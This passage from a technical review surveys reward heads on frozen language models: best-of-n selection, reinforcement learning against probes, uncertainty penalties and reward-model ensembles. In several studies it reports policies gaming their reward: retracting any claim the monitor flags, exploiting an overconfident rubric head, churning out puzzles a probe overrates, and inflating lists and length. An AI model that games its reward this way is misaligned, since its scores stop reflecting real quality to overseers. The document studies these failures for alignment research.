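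The heads did not help on captions. Averaged over four tests, about 37% of the generators' default captions mentioned an object that was not in the image, compared with 40% of the captions picked by the head on the eight-billion-parameter model. Perfect picks would have reduced the rate to 8%. The heads could still recognise the kind of error they had learned from, ranking a caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time. However, the planted error changed the score by only 0.3 to 1.1 standard deviations of the scores in the pool of 16 captions, so other differences among the captions could easily outweigh it.

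The researchers next trained the head on 3,462 pairs of the generators' own responses, where an automatic check had found one response in each pair correct and the other wrong. With this head, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell to 32%, 5.1 points lower than for the default captions. On a set of captioning prompts left out of training, the share fell by 4.1 points. The head's accuracy on VL-RewardBench dropped from 67.9% to 61.5%. The training pairs now resembled the choices the head had to make, but not the comparisons in the benchmark.

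This trade-off may be avoidable. With the four-billion-parameter backbone, a head trained first on edited captions and then on 2,400 checked pairs scored 69.0% on VL-RewardBench, up from 68.0% before the second stage. The method also worked for generated pictures. When a retrained head picked from 12 candidates, the share of picks that passed an automatic check was 5.4 points higher than with random choice (95% interval 0.5 to 10.3).

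The same object check labelled the training data and tested the captions, so the result shows that the captions mentioned fewer absent objects, not that they were more truthful in general. Training the generator on the checked pairs reduced the share of faulty captions from 44.6% to 41.4%, but training on randomly ordered pairs reduced it to 41.2%, so the checking had no clear benefit there.

### Reading the generator's own hidden states

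A language model computes hidden states for every answer it writes, so a head that reads them can score the answer without a second model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, use this in a method called SWIFT. It joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector h_t for each token t, then computes a reward r_t and a gate g_t between 0 and 1:

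r_t = b·h_t + b₀

g_t = σ(a·h_t + a₀)

R = (Σ g_t r_t) / (Σ g_t).

The gates let important tokens count for more. If two tokens have rewards of 2 and −3 and gates of 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 1.5, whereas a plain average would be −0.5. The gates also make the score nonlinear, although both of its parts are linear. Removing the gates lowered average accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 57.5% to 54.8%. The largest contributions to the score tended to come from numbers, the formatting around the final answer and the marker that ends the response.

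Guo and colleagues trained a separate head for each generator and dataset, using 6,000 problems with eight answers each. The labels record whether the final answer was correct, so SWIFT learns to predict correctness rather than human preference. The head for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model has about 270,000 weights. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems, averaged over three instruction-tuned generators with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A single answer was correct 45.7% of the time.

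| Scorer | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | 54.3% | 58.5% | 59.7% |
| Skywork 8B | 50.9% | 53.3% | 54.6% |
| Eurus 7B, fine-tuned on the same answers | 49.6% | 52.4% | 51.3% |
| UltraRM 13B | 50.4% | 50.3% | 49.6% |
| Starling 7B | 47.9% | 46.8% | 45.3% |

UltraRM's and Starling's picks got worse as n grew. The original Eurus model's picks showed an even clearer decline on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems. The Ministral generator answered 56.6% correctly with a single attempt. Eurus's picks were correct only 48.4% of the time at n = 4, 34.6% at 16 and 27.2% at 64, while SWIFT's were correct 75.2%, 75.8% and 78.0% of the time at the same values of n.

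SWIFT had an advantage because it was trained on the task it was tested on, with answers from the same generator. Guo and colleagues state that the developers of four of the six rival models also used MATH and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. But those models were not trained on these generators' answers, and the comparison also included AQuA and tests of code comprehension, common sense and tracking coin flips.

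Fine-tuning Eurus on the same problems and answers as SWIFT removed about three-quarters of SWIFT's lead. Averaged over all six datasets, SWIFT scored 77.5%, the original Eurus 63.2% and the fine-tuned Eurus 73.7%. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Eurus with LoRA at rank 4, and a more thorough attempt might have narrowed the gap further. The two methods also use different backbones, so the remaining 3.8 points can't be attributed to freezing alone.

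SWIFT does not need every layer. With the eight-billion-parameter Llama, a version that used four layers averaged 74.5% on the three mathematics datasets, compared with 74.6% for the version that used every layer. The four-layer head has about 33,000 weights.

In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) obtained similar results with a transformer of about two million parameters that reads a frozen Qwen3 generator's last-layer hidden states at the end of each reasoning step. When choosing the best of eight solutions, it matched or beat a text-only verifier with 55 million parameters in 15 of 16 combinations of generator and mathematics dataset. When Li and Zhu gave the transformer text instead of hidden states, it ranked correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem little better than chance. A seven-billion-parameter model that scores each step of the text still did better than the transformer on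 the harder problems.

### Selecting across prompts

Developers who filter training data often keep the highest-scoring responses from a pool that covers many prompts. Bradley–Terry training leaves a constant undetermined for each prompt, and this constant can affect which responses they keep. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured its effect with six reward models and 1,512 responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The highest-scoring 30% had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

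They then subtracted the model's average score for each prompt, estimated from separate responses, from its scores for that prompt. This changes neither pairwise accuracy nor best-of-n, but it lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The average drop was 0.25 points for the three models trained on pairwise preferences and 0.11 for the three trained on ratings. The pairwise models had therefore learned useful per-prompt constants, even though their training loss did not require it.

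Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also fine-tuned two versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The first learned both the average rating for each prompt and the differences between responses, while the second learned only the differences. The second version had higher pairwise accuracy (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses it selected were rated 0.12 points lower on average. Ratings of individual responses can therefore be worth collecting for filtering across prompts, even if they do not improve pairwise accuracy.

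## Reinforcement learning against a score read from a frozen model

Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning can make a rare kind of response common if the reward head overrates it. How training can raise the score depends on which model's hidden states the head reads.

### Whose hidden states the head reads

Suppose a linear head with weights (1, −0.5) reads the hidden states of the policy being trained. A response with the hidden state (2, 1) scores 1.5. If an update changes the policy so that the same response produces (3, 1), its score rises to 2.5. If the head instead read a fixed copy of the original model, the score would stay at 1.5.

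The policy's average score on a prompt x is

J = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x, y),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y, and r is the score. A small update to the policy changes J by approximately

Σ_y r × (change in π) + Σ_y π × (change in r).

The first sum comes from writing different text and the second from scoring the same text differently. If the head reads a fixed copy of the model, the second sum is always zero. If it reads the model being trained, PPO and similar algorithms estimate only the first sum, because they treat the score as a constant. They therefore do not push the hidden states directly towards higher scores. But every update still changes those states, so the scores can drift away from what the head learned to measure. A training method that sends gradients back through the head does push the states directly.

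Keeping a frozen copy of the model takes extra memory, and scoring each response takes another forward pass. But the scorer needs only the text the policy generates.

### Text that a fixed copy misjudges

A fixed copy keeps the score of each text constant, but the score can still be wrong. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a flaw, and the head wrongly scores these responses 3 points above all the others, which get equal scores. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.5, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a flawed response by e⁶, or about 400, so about 29% of its responses have the flaw. Training the head on new comparisons in which flawed responses lose would help only if the copy's features already separate flawed responses from sound ones.

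### Correcting doubtful claims

In February 2026, Prasad and colleagues used a frozen copy of Gemma-3-12B-IT to reward a policy for dealing with its own false claims. Gemma first gave long answers to about 20,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted about 5 million checkable claims from the answers and looked them up on the web. It found support for 65% of the claims and none for 23%, and had too little information about the rest.

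Gemma then received each unsupported claim again, with a warning that it might be wrong, and had to maintain, correct or retract it. Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right claim.

The researchers trained four probes on these labels. One marks where each claim begins and ends, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false. The other two supply the reward, one for corrections (489,260 training examples) and one for retractions (138,498). Both reward probes use attention with learned query vectors to compute weighted averages of the tokens' hidden states, which a linear layer turns into probabilities.

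The original Gemma also acts as a written judge of whether a correction or retraction is readable and specific. The paper describes the reward as a product, in which the judge's verdicts switch the probe's score on or off. The detailed rules are:

| What the policy writes | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unreadable, badly formatted or too long | −0.2 |
| Too vague, or not the action the policy said it was taking | 0 |
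| A specific correction | Probability of a successful fix, limited to 0.1–0.95 |
| A correction that fails a stricter test of specificity | The same, but at most 0.65 |
| A retraction | 0.65 × (probability of a correct retraction − λ), with the bracket limited to 0.1–0.95 |

Retractions are easier than corrections, so λ discouraged the policy from relying on them. λ started at zero and changed at each step by 0.2 times the difference between the share of retractions and the 40% target. Training lasted 360 steps with a weak KL penalty (weight 0.02). Every 192 steps, the current policy became the penalty's new reference, so the penalty did not tie the policy to the original model throughout.

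### Where the 58% reduction comes from

The original model made an average of 17.5 false claims per answer. After training, the policy made 15.8 without any help, a reduction of 10% from the original number. With the monitoring probes switched on, the policy stops at each doubtful claim and adds a correction or retraction. These additions lead it to make fewer false claims in the rest of the answer, which lowers the average to 9.6 and adds 35 percentage points to the reduction. The corrections and retractions themselves add another 13 points, after subtracting the cases where they damage a true claim, for a total reduction of 58%.

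Much of this does not depend on reinforcement learning. Applying the paper's formulas to its results for the original model, with the same monitor but no training, gives a reduction of about 31%:

| Source of the reduction | Original model with monitor | Trained policy with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false claims without help | 0 points | 10 points |
| More careful text after a correction or retraction | 26 points | 35 points |
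| Claims fixed or withdrawn, minus true claims damaged | 5 points | 13 points |
| Total | 31% | 58% |

For the trained policy's figures, the reward probes picked the best of 32 corrections or retractions, but taking a single sample lowers the total by only a point or two. Training on the probes' scores therefore accounts for roughly 25 of the 58 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reward probes' training examples reached a total of 39% in a single run and did not reduce false claims when the monitor was not used.

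The probes also judged corrections better than Gemma itself did when asked for written grades from 1 to 10. Without any training of the policy, a single attempt resolved 17% of the false claims that the monitor caught. Choosing the best of 256 attempts by the probes' scores raised this to 34%, but choosing by the written grades raised it to only 22%. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on Gemma's written grades made more false claims than before.

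Prasad and colleagues estimate that rewarding the first 300 steps with Gemini and web search would have cost at least $344,064, or 90 times the $3,818 cost of using the probes. The probe figure excludes the labels used to train them. Gemini checked the 5 million claims in batches of ten, twice each, and graded about 659,000 corrections and retractions. At the same price, and with one search per request, those labels would cost about $58,000. Including them, a single run with Gemini would cost five to six times as much as one with the probes, although later runs could reuse the probes.

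### Signs of exploitation

Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier for the policy than evading the probes, though they add that longer optimisation might change this. Several checks support their conclusion. The policy's unaided answers contained 63.4 claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not simply make fewer claims. Gemini preferred those answers to the original model's 50.9% of the time. Most benchmark scores barely changed, though MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

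They also compared reading the reward probes from the original model with reading them from the trained policy. Choosing the best of 32 attempts resolved about 55% of the detected false claims in both cases. Training against the frozen original model had not made the policy's own states misleading for this purpose, so a developer can run the trained policy without keeping the original.

The policy also exploited gaps in the reward. Before training, when the monitor flagged a true claim, the policy stood by the claim 29% to 44% of the time. After training, it almost never did. The reward has no term for defending a true claim, so the policy learned to correct or withdraw whatever the monitor flagged. This had a limited effect because the monitor flagged only about one true claim per answer, but it would matter more with a less accurate monitor.

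Early in training, the policy also shifted toward the easier reward. By step 60, it correctly retracted about 50% of detected false claims, up from 13%, and fixed less than 3%, down from 4%. By step 96, retractions had fallen to 21% and fixes had risen to 10%, as would be expected if the rising λ had made retractions less rewarding. Both changes followed from what the designers had chosen to reward and did not require the probes to misjudge any text.

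A rarer failure affected about 3% of the monitored answers. In one, the policy correctly fixed a detail about a legal case, then wrote that it had never heard of the case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had written.

The checks share a weakness because Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers, with the same prompts and search tools. A policy that exploited one of Gemini's errors would therefore look successful. The researchers reviewed more than 500 randomly chosen labels by hand, but the main results do not include an independent human comparison of the two models' answers.

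### Judging answers against a rubric

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to the standard reward head. They froze Qwen3 models and fitted a linear classifier to the last token's hidden state. The model reads a question, an answer and one criterion from a rubric, such as "Applies the correct formula", and the head estimates the probability pⱼ that the answer meets it. With weights wⱼ for the criteria, the reward is the weighted average

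R = Σⱼ |wⱼ| pⱼ / Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

GPT-4o supplied the labels instead of people. In a check on 100 answers from a related dataset, a human annotator agreed with 90.9% of its verdicts, weighted by importance. Most disagreements concerned softer qualities such as clarity and completeness.

The main test used science questions with 6 to 11 criteria each. The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". It also shows GPT-4o's scores for policies trained against each head.

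| Frozen backbone | Written verdicts (macro-F1) | Linear head (macro-F1) | Score of policy trained on the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.413 | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.443 | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.496 | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.609 | 0.864 | 0.506 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model's hidden states contain information that its written verdicts do not express. In a third of the test decisions, its head was right and its written verdict was wrong, while the reverse was true in only 7.8%. In most of the written verdicts' errors, the model passed an answer that GPT-4o had failed.

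But the head had been trained on GPT-4o's labels and the written judge had not. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the same model to write GPT-4o's verdicts, its macro-F1 rose from 0.443 to 0.708, which closed more than half of the gap. On their other dataset, where every rubric has six criteria, the fine-tuned written judge reached 90.2% accuracy, compared with 87.5% for the head on the original model.

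The heads needed few labels. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's head reached 0.767 with answers to 50 training questions and 0.805 with answers to 100. Averaging the hidden states instead of using only the last token's hidden state lowered the score from 0.834 to 0.761, probably because the criterion comes at the end of the prompt, so only the tokens after it can reflect whether the answer meets it.

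The head's macro-F1 fell to 0.741 when the test also included answers from two unfamiliar model families. A separate test measured the effect of changing the subject. On science, a head trained on science rubrics scored 0.754 and one trained on medical rubrics scored 0.702. On medicine, the science head scored 0.718 and the medical head 0.782. These losses are moderate, but GPT-4o labelled both datasets and the rubrics have the same form.

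### Training on the rubric heads

For reinforcement learning, Xie and colleagues fitted new heads to 3,766 labelled criteria from 500 answers, which cost about $2.43. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without chat training, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. After 800 steps, GPT-4o graded the trained model's answers to 100 reserved questions.

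The policy's score rose from 0.232 to 0.643 with the 1.7-billion-parameter head, compared with 0.594 when an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge wrote the verdicts. Judging took 2.3 hours with the head instead of 25, but the whole run was only 21% shorter because generating answers and updating the policy also took time. The researchers asked the judge for a verdict without an explanation, so the comparison does not test a judge that reasons first.

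There is only weak evidence that the head trained a better policy than the written judge. The 95% intervals overlap widely (0.573 to 0.708 for the head and 0.523 to 0.662 for the judge), and each result comes from one run. GPT-4o both trained the head and graded the final answers, which favours the head over a judge that GPT-4o did not train.

The evidence for improvement over the original model is much stronger. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, annotators from the research team preferred the trained policy's answer 72 times and the original model's 6 times, with 13 ties and 9 unsure. Accuracy also rose from 33.5% to 38.8% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with known correct answers, so this gain does not depend on judging by GPT-4o. Xie and colleagues did not run these two checks on the policy trained with written verdicts.

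The clearest sign of reward hacking comes from the eight-billion-parameter head. It was the most accurate on fixed answers but trained the worst policy. Xie and colleagues examined eight groups of four answers from the end of each of three runs:

| Reward | Average reward at the end | Average spread within a group | GPT-4o's score on reserved questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B head | 0.911 | 0.032 | 0.643 |
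| 8B head | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 0.506 |
| 8B written judge | 0.706 | 0.102 | 0.594 |

The eight-billion-parameter head gave almost perfect scores to everything the policy wrote, while GPT-4o gave the policy about half marks. GPT-4o gave zero to one answer, which repeated the marker that opens an assistant's reply. The smaller head also scored its policy far higher than GPT-4o did. The samples are small and come from different sets of questions, so the gaps are only rough.

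Once all four answers score nearly 1.000, the head no longer provides a useful training signal. Standard GRPO can make this worse because it divides each group's scores by their spread, which can turn differences of 0.0005 into full-sized updates. The paper does not track GPT-4o's score during training, so it is unclear whether the policy improved and then declined or stopped improving early. Either way, accuracy on a fixed set of answers was a poor predictor of which head would train the best policy.

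### Writing tasks of the right difficulty

*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, June 2026) used the same arrangement to train models that write exercises for other models. An exercise is useful if the model attempting it, the solver, sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. For mathematics and coding puzzles, this meant one, two or three correct solutions in eight attempts. Running the solver on every new exercise is slow, especially for software bugs, where one attempt can take tens of minutes.

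The researchers ran the solver once on a large collection of exercises and trained a probe on a frozen copy's hidden states to predict which exercises were useful. During reinforcement learning, an exercise that failed a basic validity check got a fixed penalty, and a valid one got the probe's raw score. This setup doesn't involve preferences, but the solver's results are a more objective check than another model's rating.

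The share of useful coding puzzles rose from 10.1% to 20.0% with a three-billion-parameter solver and from 5.3% to 12.6% with a seven-billion-parameter one. The probes were weak, with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on useful puzzles and on useless ones) of 59% to 66%. Evidently, a probe can improve a policy without being very accurate, as long as it ranks the policy's current outputs somewhat better than chance.

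The scorer reads only text, so the policy can also come from a different model family. Wolf and colleagues trained Mistral-7B against their probe on a frozen Qwen model, which raised the share of useful coding puzzles from 5.2% to 9.6%.

Scoring with a fixed copy did not stop the generator from mostly writing one kind of puzzle that scored well. Sorting puzzles made up about 74% of the trained generator's output for the smaller solver, while the original generator's most common topic made up 32%.

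The software experiment shows a more direct misjudgement. The table covers valid bugs in code repositories that neither the probe nor the policy had trained on:

| How often the solver fixed the bug | Original generator | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| Every time (too easy) | 72.1% | 19.6% |
| Sometimes (useful) | 9.8% | 19.6% |
| Never (too hard) | 18.0% | 60.8% |

Training doubled the share of useful bugs but more than tripled the share that the solver never fixed. The probe may have learned to recognise difficulty in general, and the policy then made some bugs too hard. Only 6 of the original generator's 61 bugs were useful, and there was only one training run, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

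The failure was even clearer when Wolf and colleagues trained a new probe to reject the overproduced puzzles and used it as the only reward. The policy switched from those puzzles to very easy ones about text strings. Almost all of its output (99.7%) was valid, but only 1.8% was useful. In all these runs, the policy raised its reward by writing exercises that the probe overrated.

### A reward model that follows the policy

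*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (January 2026) introduces R2M, a method meant to reduce the harm from distribution shift during training by having the reward model adapt to the policy as it changes. R2M starts from a fully trained reward model, keeps its backbone frozen, and continues to train its scoring layers.

The backbone turns a response into a vector H, as usual. An added attention layer uses H to pick out relevant information from the policy's final-layer hidden states for every token, which gives a second vector Ĥ. The reward head then scores the mixture

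(1 − ω) Ĥ + ω H.

The weight ω starts at 1 and falls to a set minimum during training, so the policy's states gradually gain influence. After each policy update, R2M updates the attention layer and the head but not the backbone.

These updates use no new human labels. R2M labels the highest-scoring response in each group as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, then applies the Bradley–Terry loss. A second loss term widens the differences between scores within a group. Self-labelling can strengthen the reward model's errors, because a response that the model overrates becomes a "preferred" example in the next update.

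The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained policy's output. All the policies were trained with RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. The chat results are for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and are adjusted for length.

| Reward model during training | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 22.9% | 42.3% |
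| Fixed reward model | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Reward model trained further beforehand, then fixed | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Only the head updated during training | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

The policy's states seem to contribute. Replacing them with random noise lowered the chat result from 34.5% to 25.4%. Using the states without training the new layers gave 24.4%, so the reward model has to learn how to use them. After training, R2M predicted 78.6% of the preferences in UltraFeedback's test set, up from 72.3% for the original reward model. However, an AI model produced those preference labels, and the policy trained on prompts from the same collection.

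R2M also let the policy move further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, while its win rate improved. The paper takes this as evidence that R2M resists over-optimisation. But it reports win rates for the finished policies, not gold reward throughout training, so it does not show where further optimisation would start to do harm. It also does not test how much of R2M's rising reward came from better responses and how much from changes in the policy's states or the scoring layers. Scoring the same responses at the start and end of training would separate the two.

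### No matched test on human preferences

None of these four papers compares a reward head on a frozen model with a fine-tuned reward model after training both on the same human preferences and optimising a policy equally hard against each. Instead of human preferences, Prasad and colleagues used labels from Gemini, Xie and colleagues used labels from GPT-4o, and Wolf and colleagues used a solver's results. Yang and colleagues compared GRM with ordinary reward models in their PPO runs but left out the head on a frozen model.

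The closest comparison is between two rows in the R2M results, the reward model given extra training beforehand and the one with only its head updated. Their results were within a point of each other on chat and summaries. But both started from the same fully trained reward model, and the extra training used UltraFeedback's preference pairs, while the head learned from the reward model's own rankings. On summaries, both also did worse than the unchanged reward model.

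A fair test would need to use the same backbone, labels and starting policy for both heads, compare the resulting policies at several matched levels of KL divergence, and have people, rather than the model that supplied the labels, judge the responses at each level. Matching KL divergence matters because two heads with equal pairwise accuracy can have very different scales, and doubling every score a head gives has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving the KL penalty β. Using the same β for both could therefore optimise the policy much harder against one head than the other.

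## Measuring and penalising the head's uncertainty

Zhu and colleagues handled poorly covered directions with pessimism, which subtracts a penalty from uncertain scores. For a linear head on fixed features, a short formula gives the uncertainty, so the penalty takes very little compute.

### A formula for the uncertainty of a score

Suppose that, before training, each of the head's weights could plausibly be any draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. Comparisons with difference vectors v₁ to vₙ narrow that range. The narrowing depends on the matrix

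Σ = λI + v₁v₁ᵀ + … + vₙvₙᵀ,

which is, up to scale, the one in Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's error bound. The uncertainty of the score of a response with hidden state h is

u = √(h · Σ⁻¹h).

The head's uncertainty is small when many training pairs differed along the directions that make up h. The ridge term λI keeps it finite in directions along which no pair differed.

The full derivation also multiplies each vvᵀ by σ(m)σ(−m), where m is the pair's score gap, so pairs that the head already ranks confidently add less to Σ. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, leaves these factors out so that a new label only adds a term to Σ. With 2,048 coordinates, Σ has 4.2 million entries. A developer inverts it once, and computing the uncertainty for each response then takes about 4 million multiplications, far fewer than a pass through the backbone.

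For a two-dimensional example, suppose that 399 training pairs differ by 1 in the first feature only, 3 pairs differ by 1 in the second only, and λ = 1. Then Σ has 400 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the fitted weights are (1, 0.8), two responses compare as follows:

| Response | Hidden state | Score | Uncertainty | Score minus uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
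| B | (1, 2) | 2.6 | 1.00 | 1.60 |

B has the higher score, but most of that score comes from a feature whose weight was estimated from three comparisons. Subtracting the uncertainty gives A the higher score.

This choice favours caution over the best guess. The gap of 0.6 in B's favour has a standard error of 1.0, so B is still better with a probability of about 73% if the model's assumptions hold. Caution makes more sense in reinforcement learning, where a policy can keep increasing the second feature and so magnify the effect of any error in that feature's weight. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that the direction of the adjustment depends on the goal. For normally distributed scores and a KL penalty of strength β, the adjusted score is the average score minus u²/(2β) if the goal is to prepare for an unfavourable reward, and the average plus the same amount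 if the goal is to average over the plausible rewards.

The uncertainty can also help choose which pairs to label. Labelling one more pair that differs in the second feature would lower B's uncertainty from 1.00 to 0.90, while labelling one that differs in the first would barely change it. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses this kind of estimate to choose which comparisons to show people, with a head of about 512 weights on a frozen language model.

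### Features of the prompt

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so features of the prompt cancel in v and count as unexplored in Σ. Suppose the hidden states in the example have a third coordinate that describes the prompt and equals 10 for both responses. It adds 100 to h · Σ⁻¹h for each, which raises the uncertainties to 10.00 and 10.05. Subtracting them from the scores now leaves B ahead, because uncertainty about a constant that both scores share has shrunk the gap between the uncertainties to 0.05. Replacing h with h − h_ref in the formula, where h_ref comes from another response to the same prompt, removes the problem.

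### Errors that the formula cannot detect

If the backbone gives the same hidden state to a response with a safe dose and one with a dangerous dose, the head gives both the same score and the same uncertainty. Training on many pairs with similar hidden states can make that uncertainty tiny, but the two scores will still be identical.

The formula also assumes that a linear head on these features can express what people want. In the earlier example where 70% of prompts ask for long answers, the best linear head is wrong about every prompt that asks for a short one. After 10,000 comparisons, it scores long answers about 0.85 above short ones, with an uncertainty of 0.01. More comparisons would reduce that uncertainty further without correcting the errors.

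### Ordinary and preference-trained backbones

*RewardUQ* tested the formula on frozen Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and on Skywork reward models, which are Qwen3 models further trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Its main measure rises with confident correct rankings on RewardBench and falls with confident wrong ones. The linear head did best in most settings, although an ensemble of small nonlinear heads beat it after training on UltraFeedback.

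Both kinds of frozen head depended heavily on the Skywork features. On the original Qwen3 models, they did worse than methods that also trained the backbone. The formula therefore seems most useful when the backbone learned much about preferences before it was frozen, but it leaves out any uncertainty from that earlier training. *RewardUQ* did not use the estimates to train policies.

### Adversarial policy optimisation

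Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) brought a similar formula into reinforcement learning in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. They fine-tuned their whole reward model, a seven-billion-parameter Llama, and treated its last-layer features as fixed only when they calculated the uncertainty.

Their matrix M sums hhᵀ over every training response rather than vvᵀ over every pair. Features of the prompt therefore count as covered, as does any other feature that both responses in each pair share, even though the comparisons provide no information about the weights of these features.

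The first check of the estimate used a 13-billion-parameter gold model, 30% wrong labels and no KL penalty. The uncertainty rose as ordinary PPO widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. It followed the gap more closely than disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did, especially on summaries.

Their training method, AdvPO, imagines an adversary who can replace the head's weights w with any w′ for which (w′ − w) · M(w′ − w) is at most b². Let g be the average hidden state of the policy's responses minus the average for a set of reference responses. The adversary's best choice lowers the policy's lead over the references from w·g to

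w·g − b√(g · M⁻¹g).

The penalty thus depends on how far the policy has moved on average. With the matrix from the two-dimensional example as M, two responses that differ from the references by (0, 2) and (0, −2) would each have an uncertainty of 1.00, but AdvPO would not penalise them because their average difference is zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that penalising the average is less pessimistic than penalising each response, but it also means that overrated responses to different prompts can cancel out.

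For the final evaluation, they trained reward models on human preferences. GPT-4 compared the policies' answers in both orders, and three people voted whenever its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. The table shows how often AdvPO won, tied and lost on 200 chat prompts and 100 summaries:

| AdvPO's opponent | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31%, 49%, 20% | 75%, 7%, 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5%, 39.5%, 25% | 55%, 6%, 39% |
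| Same uncertainty, penalty on each response | 36%, 39.5%, 24.5% | 67%, 3%, 30% |
| Ensemble of three smaller reward models | 43%, 26.5%, 30.5% | 77%, 3%, 20% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5%, 33%, 30.5% | 74%, 9%, 17% |

AdvPO beat every method it was compared with, but on summaries much of its advantage came from the reference responses. Removing them hurt AdvPO about as much as replacing it with ordinary PPO. AdvPO led PPO with the same references by 16 points, with a standard error of about 10.

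Other methods change what the uncertainty covers. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) extends it from the head to the LoRA matrices in the backbone. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) computes the matrix from the initial policy's responses instead of preference data, so the penalty grows as the features of new responses move away from those typical of the initial policy.

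### Ensembles of reward models

Disagreement among several reward models is another sign of uncertainty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares an ensemble's average score with two cautious alternatives, the lowest score and the average minus a multiple of the scores' variance. The ensemble had five reward models, all fine-tuned in full from one pretrained Pythia model. They differed only in the new head's starting weights and the order of the data. A seven-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores.

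When 25% of the labels were wrong and the reward models had 44 million parameters, all three ways of combining scores improved the final best-of-n result by up to about 75% over a single model. Averaging the scores still led to over-optimisation, but the two cautious scores avoided it even at n = 12,500. In PPO, the cautious scores reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which also lowered the final gold reward.

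Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human preferences in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned five reward models from each. At each size, the 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on familiar pairs, but two models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses from a pool of 16 more than half the time.

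Reward models that shared a pretraining seed also shared mistakes. When one of them picked a response, the others scored it higher than models with different pretraining seeds did. Summaries chosen by best-of-n with the largest single reward models beat the starting policy's summaries in 85.3% of comparisons, as judged by a still larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 90% for one whose members differed in pretraining seed.

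Even an ensemble of reward models with different pretraining did not stop reward hacking. About 8% of both preferred and rejected chat responses in the training data contained lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length and copied much more of the source text. The reward models all gave these changes higher scores, so measuring disagreement between them did not reveal the problem. A penalty for unusual features might catch summaries far longer than any in training, but it would be less likely to catch lists, since thousands of training responses contained them.

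### Several heads on one backbone

Heads that share a frozen backbone can disagree even less. Linear heads trained to convergence on the same pairs, with a penalty on the squared length of the weights, end up identical. Designers can create disagreement by training each head on a different random sample of the pairs, or by pulling each one towards its own random starting weights. Such heads disagree most in the directions that the comparisons constrain least, which u already measures.

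Averaging more heads cannot remove an error that comes from their shared features. Suppose the error common to all heads has a standard deviation of 1 and each head's separate error has one of 0.5. The scores of five heads then differ by about 0.5, but the error of their average has a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.25/5), or 1.02. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result for policies, that growing an ensemble with a shared bias leads to the policy that is best for the biased average reward. Averaging can still remove errors that differ between heads, as it did for Sun and colleagues' heads on stored embeddings.

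In some designs, the heads share a backbone that has already learned from preferences. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) partially trains Gemma-2B on preferences with one head, adds nine more, then freezes the backbone and trains only the ten heads. Disagreement among the heads does not capture mistakes from the first stage, because all ten share it.

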